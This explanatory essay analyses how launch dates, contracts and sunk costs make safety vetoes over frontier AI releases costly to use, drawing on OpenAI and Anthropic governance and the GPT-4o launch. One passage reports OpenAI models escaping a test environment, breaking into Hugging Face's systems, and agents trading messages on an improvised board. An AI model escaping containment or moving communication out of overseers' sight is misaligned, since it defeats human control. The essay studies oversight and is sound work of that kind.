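# How launch dates and customer commitments make AI safety vetoes too costly to use

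## Who can stop an AI release, and when the decision is made

A safety veto is the formal power to stop or delay the release of an AI model on safety grounds. Starting in September 2023, companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published rules on when they would hold a model back. By December 2025, twelve companies had a frontier safety policy, a document that lists the dangerous abilities a company tests for and commits it to certain steps if a model has them. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting a planned deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

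A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales, and it loses more if it has already promised the model to someone. The veto price is how much more the developer loses if reviewers veto the release than if it goes ahead on schedule. A launch commitment is any act before the safety decision that raises the veto price, such as announcing a date, signing a delivery contract or buying advertising. How much these commitments affect the decision depends on who makes it and how late in the process they make it.

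### From training to release

OpenAI set out its order of steps in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It still called that document the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate framework for legal compliance (OpenAI, 2026).

Engineers save versions of the model as they train it, then choose one as the release candidate, the version they propose to release and reviewers judge. If they keep changing it after that, the test results will describe a different version from the one they release.

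OpenAI tests the model next, although it also tests earlier versions during development. It looks for three groups of abilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the acceleration of AI research. Testers use a variant that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Automated tests come first. If these leave doubt, OpenAI can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out harmful behavior. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report.

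The safeguards a model needs then depend on whether it reaches the High or Critical threshold. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of route to severe harm and needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report, with evidence of how well each one works and an estimate of the remaining risk.

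Reviewers read both reports and advise. Someone in authority then decides whether the candidate may be released, and recorded approval is called clearance. The review period runs from the delivery of the candidate and its evidence to the safety decision, and OpenAI's framework sets no minimum length for it. After clearance the model ships, sometimes to a limited group first.

In practice the steps overlap, as they did in OpenAI's 2026 release of its Astra model. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in part of the training of models meant for deployment and committed OpenAI to revising the Preparedness Framework. On September 1,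 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical finding, and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that a broad release was coming soon. The release came on September 3, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

So 27 days separated the first public warning from the launch, and only two days separated the confirmed finding from the launch. Whether "soon" was a launch commitment depends on the date of the clearance, because saying it before clearance would have made a refusal somewhat harder, while saying it afterward would only have announced a decision already made.

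A company can make other commitments much earlier. It may reserve computing capacity and describe its next model to investors before training ends. Once an early version works well enough to demonstrate, sales staff can negotiate delivery terms and partners can start building products. Event bookings, advertising and the public date probably tend to come later, during the work on safeguards and the review. Companies seldom publish when they do these things, so this order is approximate. But clearance is nearly the last step before launch, and many commercial preparations take longer than the time between the two. A company that wants customers, partners and publicity ready on launch day therefore has a reason to commit itself before it knows whether the model will be cleared.

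OpenAI's framework has no rule on when staff may announce a launch date or sign a delivery contract. But about a week after it launched its GPT-4o model, OpenAI (2024) promised "additional time for safety testing before major launches".

### Stopping power at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, is the first to review a release. The chief executive or a designee appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower release. Under the framework, it also strives to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which inclines it toward solutions that let a launch go ahead as planned.

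OpenAI's advisory group has no formal veto. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The group also cannot block a launch by withholding its advice, because OpenAI wrote in the framework that leadership can decide without the group and that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

The power to veto a release belongs to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee's powers gained stronger legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists conditions that include the committee's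 power to require mitigation, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes the same power and provides for a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

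The framework and the memorandum seem to set different defaults. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and the board may reverse one, so the model ships if the directors do nothing. With an ordinary approval right, the model waits until the committee agrees. Which default OpenAI follows in practice depends on the wording of the contract. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, was still asking the company to disclose that wording.

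Both attorneys general also secured a rule that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The California text applies the same rule to committee members' decisions. Read strictly, the rule bars the committee from weighing most of the cost of a veto, since lost sales and contract penalties fall on stockholders.

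It probably achieves less than that. A director can recast a commercial loss as a loss to the mission, for example because less revenue means less safety research. The rule also binds only directors, not the managers who negotiate contracts and plan launches. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a safety and security issue. If setting a launch date doesn't count, the committee has no say over the date, even though the date will later make it expensive to refuse the release.

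Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee and may not sit on the company's board, though he can observe its meetings. When OpenAI reconstituted the committee in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee still had four members in November 2025. The newest member is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and government adviser. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is a director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer at the company. That appears to meet another of the October 2025 conditions, which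 called for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit board.

Before Christiano joined, every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. *Not For Private Gain* objects to that overlap and adds that two recently appointed directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The committee has used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell Fortune whether it had ever halted a release. He later testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had also held a model back on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, who quote the testimony, Kolter added that the committee had met no pushback. This is good evidence that the veto was practical to use on at least two occasions. Dates would make the evidence stronger, because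 delaying a release is easy before anyone has announced a launch, and the testimony does not show whether either request came after a public commitment.

### Stopping power at Anthropic

At Anthropic, management decides whether to release a model. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets Capability Thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it must strengthen its protections, and the Required Safeguards for each level. Under version 2.2, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as current in December 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision together. If they decide to release the model, they tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before doing so, but the policy does not require either body's consent.

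The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company designed it in 2023 to elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. Trustees who objected to a launch would have to work through the directors, who have a board's general authority over the chief executive. That process is slow when a launch is only a few days away. Anthropic revises its policy often, so these 2025 terms may have changed.

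At both companies, the first person who can refuse a release is the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue and may well have approved the launch date. The members of OpenAI's committee, by contrast, did not make the commercial plans and can halt a release on their own authority.

### Partial faits accomplis and other ways a veto fails

A fait accompli is a change made before others can decide on it, so that they must either accept it or work to undo it. Posting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download is close to a complete fait accompli, because nobody can collect the copies. A model that runs only on the company's own servers is easier to withdraw, though customers will complain. An announced launch date is only a partial fait accompli, because the model has not shipped and the reviewers can still refuse. But after the announcement, refusing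 would disappoint the customers, investors and staff who now expect the model on that day.

Launch plans can make a safety veto more expensive even if nobody intends them to. When a marketing manager books a hall early, the added cost of a veto is the same whether the manager did it because halls fill up or to pressure the safety committee. Motive may matter for deciding whom to blame, but only the cost affects how hard the veto is to use, and outsiders can estimate a cost far more easily than they can prove a motive.

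Vetoes also fail for reasons that have little to do with launch dates or customer commitments. Someone with higher authority can overrule the reviewers, as OpenAI's chief executive may do with the Safety Advisory Group. Management can also decide without the reviewers' advice, which OpenAI's framework permits.

Reviewers may also keep their authority but never learn what they need to know. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had noticed agents trading messages on an improvised board as early as May. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about earlier containment failures. The committee's members all serve part-time and rely on briefings from company leadership, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign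 that the committee has its own staff. The state of the teams behind those briefings is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

These failures need different fixes. Reviewers whom the chief executive can overrule need more authority, and reviewers who lack information need staff and access. Neither fix helps when a committee has all the authority and information it needs but still approves a doubtful model because refusing would do too much damage to the business. This failure is also the hardest to detect, because the record will show an approval, just as it would if the reviewers had found nothing wrong.

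The categories overlap in one respect. A fixed launch date makes a veto harder to use, and it also shortens the review period if the release candidate arrives late and the date doesn't move. The committee then has less evidence on the day when a veto is hardest to use.

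## How commitments raise the price of a veto

A reviewer who weighs costs will veto a release when the expected harm that the veto prevents is larger than the veto price. As a formula, the reviewer vetoes when

q × H > K

where q is the probability of a harm that the veto would prevent, H is the size of that harm in dollars, and K is the veto price. Dividing both sides by H gives a threshold, q* = K/H. The reviewer vetoes if q is above q* and approves if it is below.

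The probability q covers only harm that the veto would prevent. If a rival is about to release a model with the same dangerous ability, stopping this one may prevent little harm, in which case q is low however dangerous the model is.

A hypothetical developer has a model that might cause $2 billion of harm. Before the developer makes any commitments, a veto would cost it $20 million in sales lost while engineers fix the model. The developer then signs delivery contracts with $80 million in penalties for lateness. It also books a launch event and advertising, which would cost $10 million to replace if the launch moved. Customers plan around the date and will take $90 million of business to a rival if the model doesn't arrive on time.

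| Cost of a veto | Before commitments | After commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales lost during the fix | $20 million | $20 million |
| Contract penalties | none | $80 million |
| Business lost to a rival | none | $90 million |
| Second event and advertising | none | $10 million |
| Veto price (K) | $20 million | $200 million |
| Threshold (q* = K/H) | 1% | 10% |

A reviewer who puts q at 5% expects a veto to prevent $100 million of harm (5% of $2 billion). On the same safety evidence, the reviewer therefore vetoes if a veto costs $20 million and approves if it costs $200 million.

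Commitments change the decision only when q lies between the old threshold and the new one, that is, when the evidence about a model is worrying but not damning. A reviewer who puts q at 0.5% approves with or without the commitments, and one who puts it at 20% vetoes either way. The formula therefore doesn't imply that a heavily committed developer will release a model however dangerous it looks, and a launch that was stopped after a public announcement doesn't refute it.

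K also depends on what the reviewer orders. A two-week delay might trigger few of the penalties, while a refusal with no end date would trigger all of them. A reviewer facing a high K has a reason to ask for a short delay or a narrower release even when the evidence warrants a stronger restriction.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts far above $2 billion. With H at $200 billion, the thresholds fall to 0.01% without the commitments and 0.1% with them, which is still a tenfold difference. But probably no current test of an AI model lets reviewers tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000, so comparing the risk with the threshold can't settle the decision. A cautious reviewer would veto under either threshold because the evidence can't rule out the higher chance, while a reviewer who wants positive evidence of danger before refusing would approve under either. Someone who has to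 choose between these two approaches may well choose the second, because a veto would cost the company $200 million.

### Money already spent

Suppose the same developer spent $500 million on training the model. K excludes that money because it is a sunk cost, meaning it is gone whether or not the model ships. The original booking for the launch event is also a sunk cost. K does include the $10 million in the table, which is the price of a second event that the developer would need only after a veto.

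A late veto is more expensive than an early one, even for a reviewer who correctly ignores sunk costs. Cancelling the model before training would have saved $500 million, which would offset some or all of the lost revenue. Once that money is spent, cancelling forfeits the same revenue and saves nothing.

Many people reason imperfectly about sunk costs. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane that radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, another company began selling a faster and far more economical plane. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the money. A second group was asked whether to spend the same $1 million against the same rival, but with nothing yet invested, and only 10 of 60 said yes. To check whether people turned the project down because they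 expected a $1 million plane to be shoddy, Arkes and Blumer raised the price to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes.

Students also rated the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. Those who had already invested gave it 41 on average, and those who hadn't gave it 34. If the same thing happens in safety review, sunk money adds an imaginary amount to K and also makes the reviewer too optimistic about q. The second effect is an extrapolation, since the students were judging profits and not safety.

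The version of the experiment most relevant to independent reviewers asked students to judge a company called Acme Airlines instead of imagining themselves as its president. Of 58 students, 37 would finish the plane, while only 2 of 37 others would start it. The share who would finish was 64%, compared with 85% when students imagined being president, so most of the effect remained. In a different test, students chose between two ski trips, and whether they had paid for the trips themselves made no significant difference. Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement. Economics students who had studied sunk costs in their lectures and textbook that semester answered the ski question much as other students did.

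All of those decisions were hypothetical. Arkes and Blumer's one test with real money took place at a university theater, where the first 60 people to buy season tickets were randomly assigned to pay $15 (the full price), $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't differ significantly. This evidence is weaker than the airplane results because each group had fewer than 20 people and the differences are significant only on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than the usual two-tailed test.

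A related claim is that people are most reluctant to abandon a failing plan when they chose it themselves. That would matter for AI releases, because the chief executive who approved a launch date may also decide whether the model is safe to launch. The claim goes back to a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw. Business students who felt responsible for an investment that had failed put more new money into it than students whose earlier choice had succeeded put into theirs.

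Attempts to replicate Staw's escalation finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists a 2021 attempt by Białek and colleagues, whose 365 participants showed no such escalation and invested more in the more promising projects. It records a 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. Staw's work suggests giving the later decision to someone other than the person who made the first one. Dunegan, a management researcher at Cleveland State University, tested this advice in a functioning organization and found conditional support for it.

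The role of personal responsibility is therefore uncertain. The basic sunk-cost effect seems more robust, at least on paper questionnaires. The veto-price argument doesn't depend on either. In the worked example, every dollar of K is a real future loss, and the reviewer who approves at 5% has made no reasoning error.

### What missed dates have cost companies

Outsiders can rarely see the contracts and sales forecasts that make up K, but share prices offer an indirect measure. Researchers first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then compare that with how the shares moved around the day the company announced a delay. The difference is called the abnormal return.

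Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 companies that announced they would miss a promised introduction date. Market value fell by 5.25% on average, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. The sample suits the question of vetoes fairly well because these companies broke a promise. But it includes no companies that were late without ever having named a date, so it can't separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the delay.

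Estimates since then range widely. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2007), in *Intra-Industry Effects of Delayed New Product Introductions*, collected 324 announcements of delays from 1989 to 1997 and found an average fall of 11.4%. The median was only 4.06%, so some very large falls raised the average. More than a quarter of the announcements came from drug makers. One drug maker, Centocor, lost 41% of its value within a day when it delayed a drug because the US Food and Drug Administration lacked the data to approve it. *Stock Market Reaction to Preannouncements and New Product Introduction Delays* covers 195 delays at large American companies in the S&P 500 and puts the average fall at 0.98% over three days.

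The Centocor case also shows why these figures probably overstate the veto price. Investors learned about the delay and, at the same time, that the drug might never reach the market. Similarly, if reviewers block an AI model because it is too good at cyberattacks, part of any fall in the company's shares would reflect news of the danger. That news might have come out after a launch too, so only the rest of the fall belongs in K.

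Product delays reduce some companies' market value more than others'. According to Chen and colleagues, Hendricks and Singhal found larger falls in highly competitive industries and smaller ones at large, diversified firms. They also found some evidence that companies did better if they said how long the delay would last. Mitchell (2023), in *Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays*, studied S&P 500 companies from 1999 to 2018 and found larger falls at the more profitable ones and at those that advertised heavily. An AI developer with one main product line, close rivals and a large advertising budget has most of the features linked to larger falls.

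A company seems to gain less from naming a date than it loses by missing it. The same study traced the earlier announcements for 95 of the delayed S&P 500 products and found that shares had risen by 0.52%, too little to distinguish from chance. *Product Introduction Events and Stock Returns*, by Grube, Maier and Bijmolt, combined 71 studies and found a slightly larger average rise of 0.70% for actual launches. Companies may still have good reasons to announce early that a few days of share prices wouldn't capture, such as giving customers time to prepare.

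The damage may also last. Hendricks and Singhal's later work, *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance*, covers 450 companies and reports a median decline in return on assets of between 2.70% and 3.44% over the three years around the announcement. This is weaker evidence about what a delay causes, because Georgia Tech's summary of the research, *Profits Crash When Firms Delay Product Launches*, lists poor management among the reasons for delays, and a badly managed company would probably have lost profits anyway.

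The lowest share-price estimate, a fall of 0.98%, would take $980 million off the value of a $100 billion company. Against a possible harm of $2 billion, that loss would put the reviewer's threshold at 49%. Adding it to the $200 million in the worked example would count the penalties and lost customers twice, because investors already account for them when they mark the shares down. Mitchell notes that the effect is uncertain for companies without listed shares.

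### Binding oneself in advance

Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to start building plants before opponents noticed, so that by the time they challenged the licenses, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer treat this as a way to exploit bad reasoning about sunk costs. It could also work on people who reason well, because finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one.

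In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that people can gain power over others by giving up some of their own choices. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures and holds out for more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying even $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

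Schelling described the seller's position with a term from accident law, the "last clear chance," which belongs to whoever can still prevent a crash after the other driver has lost the ability to stop. One example in the essay resembles a safety review. Legislators attach a provision to a bill at the end of a session, and the president must accept the provision or lose the whole bill. Similarly, a company that has announced a launch date and signed contracts leaves its reviewers with the last clear chance to avoid a loss, which they can do only by approving the launch.

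Unlike Schelling's seller, who loses a sale by refusing to give in, a safety reviewer who refuses loses nothing directly, because the penalties fall on the company. The pressure therefore works only on reviewers who care about the company's losses or depend on people who do. They must also know about the commitment. Schelling called the tactic a needless surrender of flexibility if the other side can't see it. A secret delivery contract raises K but not the committee's estimate of it, so the committee vetoes the launch as it would have without the contract, and the company pays the penalties.

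Contract penalties may also bind a developer less than they appear to, because they can be renegotiated. Schelling pointed out that the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party has reason to accept, because they collect nothing if the bet works as intended. Similarly, if the invented developer would rather ship a doubtful model than pay $80 million, the customer can expect no penalty money and might agree to a later delivery for far less. That is easier to arrange with one customer than with 200. Schelling noted that betting with many people could make it prohibitively expensive to bring them all into the negotiation, so many small contracts may fix a launch date more firmly than one large one.

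Reviewers can use the same tactic if they move first. In Schelling's account, a threat can't deter someone who is already committed. If, before anyone has planned a launch, a committee publishes which test results would make it refuse, the commercial staff have a reason not to make promises they may have to break. The rule has to be precise. Schelling warned that if the limits are vague, both sides will share an interest in finding that nobody crossed them.

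Schelling's essay relies on examples and contains no measurements, and he admitted that observers can seldom tell whether someone used the tactic deliberately or by accident. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later recalled seeing the idea continually confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. That is a participant's impression of bargaining between opponents, whereas most people who set launch dates are probably just trying to organize a launch.

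### Formal and real authority

Commitments can weaken a veto without anyone touching the rules that grant it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority. Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects and proposes one. In a release decision, the reviewers are the principal and management is the agent. Either can work to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e, and the principal's expected payoff is

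E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

where B is the profit from the principal's favorite project, α is the fraction of B that the principal can expect from the agent's favorite, and g(E) is the cost to the principal of becoming informed. The first term covers an informed principal, who picks the best project. The second covers an uninformed principal, who approves whatever an informed agent proposes. If E is 20% and e is 90%, the agent's proposal goes through unexamined 72% of the time, although the principal holds all the formal authority.

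Approving blindly makes sense in this model because the agent's proposal is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. Nobody can assume that about an AI release. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a project that would cause the principal a loss. Even an uninformed principal can then use formal authority effectively by withholding approval until the agent provides verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful project. OpenAI's safety committee seems to have done something similar when it requested more data.

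The case they call contingent delegation is the closest to a late safety veto. The agent may start a project without asking, and the principal can stop it afterward at a cost c. The principal's gain from stopping it is either small (less than c) or large (more than c), so the principal stops the project only when the gain is large. This is the veto-price rule, with c in place of K and the gain in place of q × H.

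Aghion and Tirole take c as fixed. They see some benefit in this cost, because an agent who expects less interference works harder to find worthwhile projects. But managers who plan a launch can raise the cost of stopping it. Once that cost exceeds the larger gain, the principal never steps in, even though its formal power to do so has not changed.

Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the principal starts investigating only when the proposal arrives, and every day of checking delays the profit. The sooner the product will become obsolete, the less checking is worthwhile and the more likely the principal is to approve the proposal without learning much. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report if they wait for the documents before getting involved. A safety committee that first hears about a model when the release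 candidate arrives is in a similar position.

### Whether an independent committee can ignore the price

This argument assumes that reviewers weigh K. An obvious objection is that an independent safety committee should not, because its members' job is to judge danger and they get no bonus for launching on time.

If a committee ignores K by setting it to zero, the rule requires a veto whenever q is above zero. Since q is never exactly zero, the committee would veto every model. To approve some models and still ignore commercial losses, it needs a fixed standard, such as a list of tests that the safeguards must pass. The company's promises don't change the threshold under a fixed standard. This is the best form of the objection, and it seems right when the standard is clear.

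Actual safety standards leave room for judgment. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and two honest people can disagree about whether they do. When the evidence is close to the line, a reviewer who would never trade safety for money may still find the safeguards sufficient if refusing would cost $200 million, but insufficient if it would cost $20 million. Neither the reviewer nor anyone else could easily tell that the cost had influenced the decision.

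The law doesn't generally require directors to disregard the company's losses. Directors of an ordinary business corporation owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and Delaware law requires their directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated public purpose. K has less weight in that balance, but directors still have to consider it. The strongest support for the objection is the stricter rule for OpenAI's directors, which excludes stockholders' interests, but not losses to the mission, from safety decisions.

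Reappointment is a less visible source of pressure, because a member who wants to stay on has a reason to consider the losses a veto would cause whoever controls the seat. At OpenAI this pressure is clearest for the Safety Advisory Group, whose one-year terms management controls. Members of the board's safety committee are further from management, despite the overlap between the two boards. There is no good public evidence that any reviewer at an AI company has softened a decision to keep a seat, and nothing in Kolter's testimony suggests it. A member who resigned over a launch could also gain in reputation, which is a reason not to soften a decision.

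Dependence on management for information is probably the most serious problem, because it affects even a committee that gives K no weight. The committee's estimate of q comes largely from reports that company staff write. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent whose goals differ sharply from the principal's does better by withholding information, since a well-informed principal is more likely to overrule the proposal. Such an agent shares more when it can't be overruled. If management's goals differ sharply from the committee's, a stronger veto may therefore make management less forthcoming, especially when a refusal would be expensive and management badly wants approval. Where the two sides mostly agree, Aghion and Tirole find that subordination can encourage communication.

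An independent committee can thus ignore K if it has a clear standard, secure seats and its own sources of information. OpenAI's committee seems to fall short on the standard and the information.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

The formula so far has counted all of H, as a public-spirited reviewer would. A company that looked only at its own accounts would count much less. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage. The developer bears some of it through lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps new regulation. If s is the share that comes back to the developer, its private threshold is

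q* = K / (s × H)

Suppose s is 10%, so the developer expects to bear $200 million of the $2 billion of possible harm. Before any commitments, its threshold is $20 million divided by $200 million, or 10%, which is ten times the public-spirited reviewer's. The commitments raise K to $200 million, which raises the threshold to 100%. A developer that counted only its own losses would then release the model unless it was certain of the harm.

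K is also smaller from society's point of view. The $80 million in penalties would go to customers, and much of the $90 million in lost business would become a rival's revenue. These losses to the developer are mostly transfers, apart from any harm to customers who have to wait or settle for a worse product. Leaving both sums out reduces K to $30 million and the threshold to 1.5%. For the same model, someone who weighed everyone's gains and losses would refuse at any probability above 1.5%, while someone who weighed only the developer's would hardly ever refuse. Commitments to customers widen this gap more than almost anything else a company can do before launch, because the losses from breaking them are mostly transfers.

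Liability law can narrow the gap by raising s. Aghion and Tirole describe a legal argument for holding a principal responsible for harm to third parties when the principal had the power to intervene and the agent can't pay for the damage. They also report growing support among legal specialists for basing liability on real authority, so that directors who oversee few activities would face more liability than directors who oversee many. A safety committee with a narrow remit and the power to halt releases would fit that description rather well. Liability is limited, though, because no court can collect more than a company and its insurers can pay. A developer worth $100 billion can bear at most about a fifth of a $500 billion catastrophe, plus whatever its insurance covers, and the share shrinks as the catastrophe grows.

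## Announced launch dates and events

### Planning backwards from a date

A launch date makes a safety veto harder to use, and it can also cut the time reviewers have to gather evidence. Reviewers can start losing time months before the public hears of the date, as soon as managers build a schedule around it.

Managers who choose the launch date first have to plan backwards from it. They reserve the last few weeks for safety testing and review, leave some spare time before that, and give the engineers whatever remains. Engineering often overruns, which can use up the spare time and then the testing time, because testers can't finish their work until there is a release candidate.

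Suppose a developer plans a launch in 20 weeks, with 12 weeks of engineering, 2 weeks of slack, and 6 weeks of testing and review. If engineering runs x weeks late and the launch doesn't move, the number of weeks left for testing and review is

6 − max(0, x − 2)

| Engineering overrun | Slack used | Time left for testing and review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 6 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
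| 5 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 2 weeks | none |

The first two weeks of engineering delay take no time away from testing, so nobody has much reason to raise an alarm. After that, each further week of delay shortens testing by a week.

Early finishes don't make up for this, because engineers who finish early will probably use the extra time to improve the model. Suppose engineering is equally likely to finish five weeks early, on time or five weeks late. Testing then gets 6, 6 or 3 weeks, an average of 5, even though engineering is on schedule on average. Late models may also need the most testing, since unexpected model behavior is a common cause of overruns.

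A short test also leaves little time to fix flaws. If it takes two weeks to find a flaw, correct it and test again, testers can complete three rounds in six weeks but only one in three weeks. When they find a flaw near the end of that single round, reviewers must accept the flaw, restrict the release or move the date.

The date also changes what people ask the reviewers. Before anyone has set one, the people who want to release a model have to show that it is ready. Once the whole company expects a launch on a certain day, anyone who wants to stop it has to give a reason. Suppose testers planned ten tests, and the model has passed the seven they have finished. If managers ask whether the tests show that the model is safe enough, an honest reviewer says no, because three results are missing, and the launch waits. If they ask whether the tests have found a reason to stop, the same reviewer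 also says no, and the launch goes ahead.

### The GPT-4o launch

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and audio, on May 13, 2024. The release was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which was then a few months old. *The Washington Post* described the preparations that July. Its main sources, all anonymous, were three people familiar with the matter and a representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests for catastrophic risks.

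OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date. In April the representative saw that there would be little time to test and spoke with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch date, the team began practice runs so that it could start testing "the moment we have the model". It booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results.

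Before it began testing the model, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. The testers did the evaluations in a single week, although some employees complained. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three sources told the Post. Some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet the launch date.

This fits the pattern of backwards planning fairly well. The testers were waiting for a model, and the date didn't move to give them more time with it. It's less clear whether engineering had overrun, since leaders may have planned a short test from the start.

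OpenAI disputed that the hurry had made the testing inadequate. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The preparedness representative said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. These accounts are compatible with the critics' version, because testers can complete every test and still leave the advisory group very little time to think about the results.

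The party has become the best-known detail, but it can't have made a veto much harder, because a company can cancel an office party cheaply. The invitations matter more as evidence that someone in the company was confident enough of a release to plan the celebration before the tests had started. The reviewers would have known that.

There is no good evidence that the launch date got a catastrophically dangerous model through review. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and OpenAI announced at the launch that the model scored no higher than Medium in any of the framework's risk categories, which was low enough for release. For the harms this team was testing for, q was probably small, so reviewers would have approved the model at almost any veto price. The fallback also kept the veto price low, because OpenAI could have refused the newest version of GPT-4o and launched another version on the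 same day, losing only the difference between the two.

A one-week test can be reasonable if testers have already found a recent version to be far below the danger threshold, because they then only need to check that the last changes made no large difference. The preparedness team had tested an earlier version, so this defense has some force here. It is weaker if the engineers made big changes late in the process, and the advisory group would have needed time to find out whether they had.

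The model also underwent safety work beyond the week of testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report published 87 days after the launch, more than 100 outside red-teamers tested versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and finishing about six weeks after it. In the first of four phases, 10 people tried early versions, and in the last, 65 worked on what the card calls final model candidates.

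Much of the red-teaming in the six weeks after the May 13 launch probably concerned a feature that most users didn't have yet. In the last phase, testers used a new voice mode in OpenAI's iPhone app. The company had held that mode back for further safety work, as The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted. The card gives start and end dates only for the whole effort, not for each phase, so some of the later work may have covered features that were already public.

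### What the lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. It also alleges that when safety staff demanded more time for red-teaming, Altman "personally overruled them".

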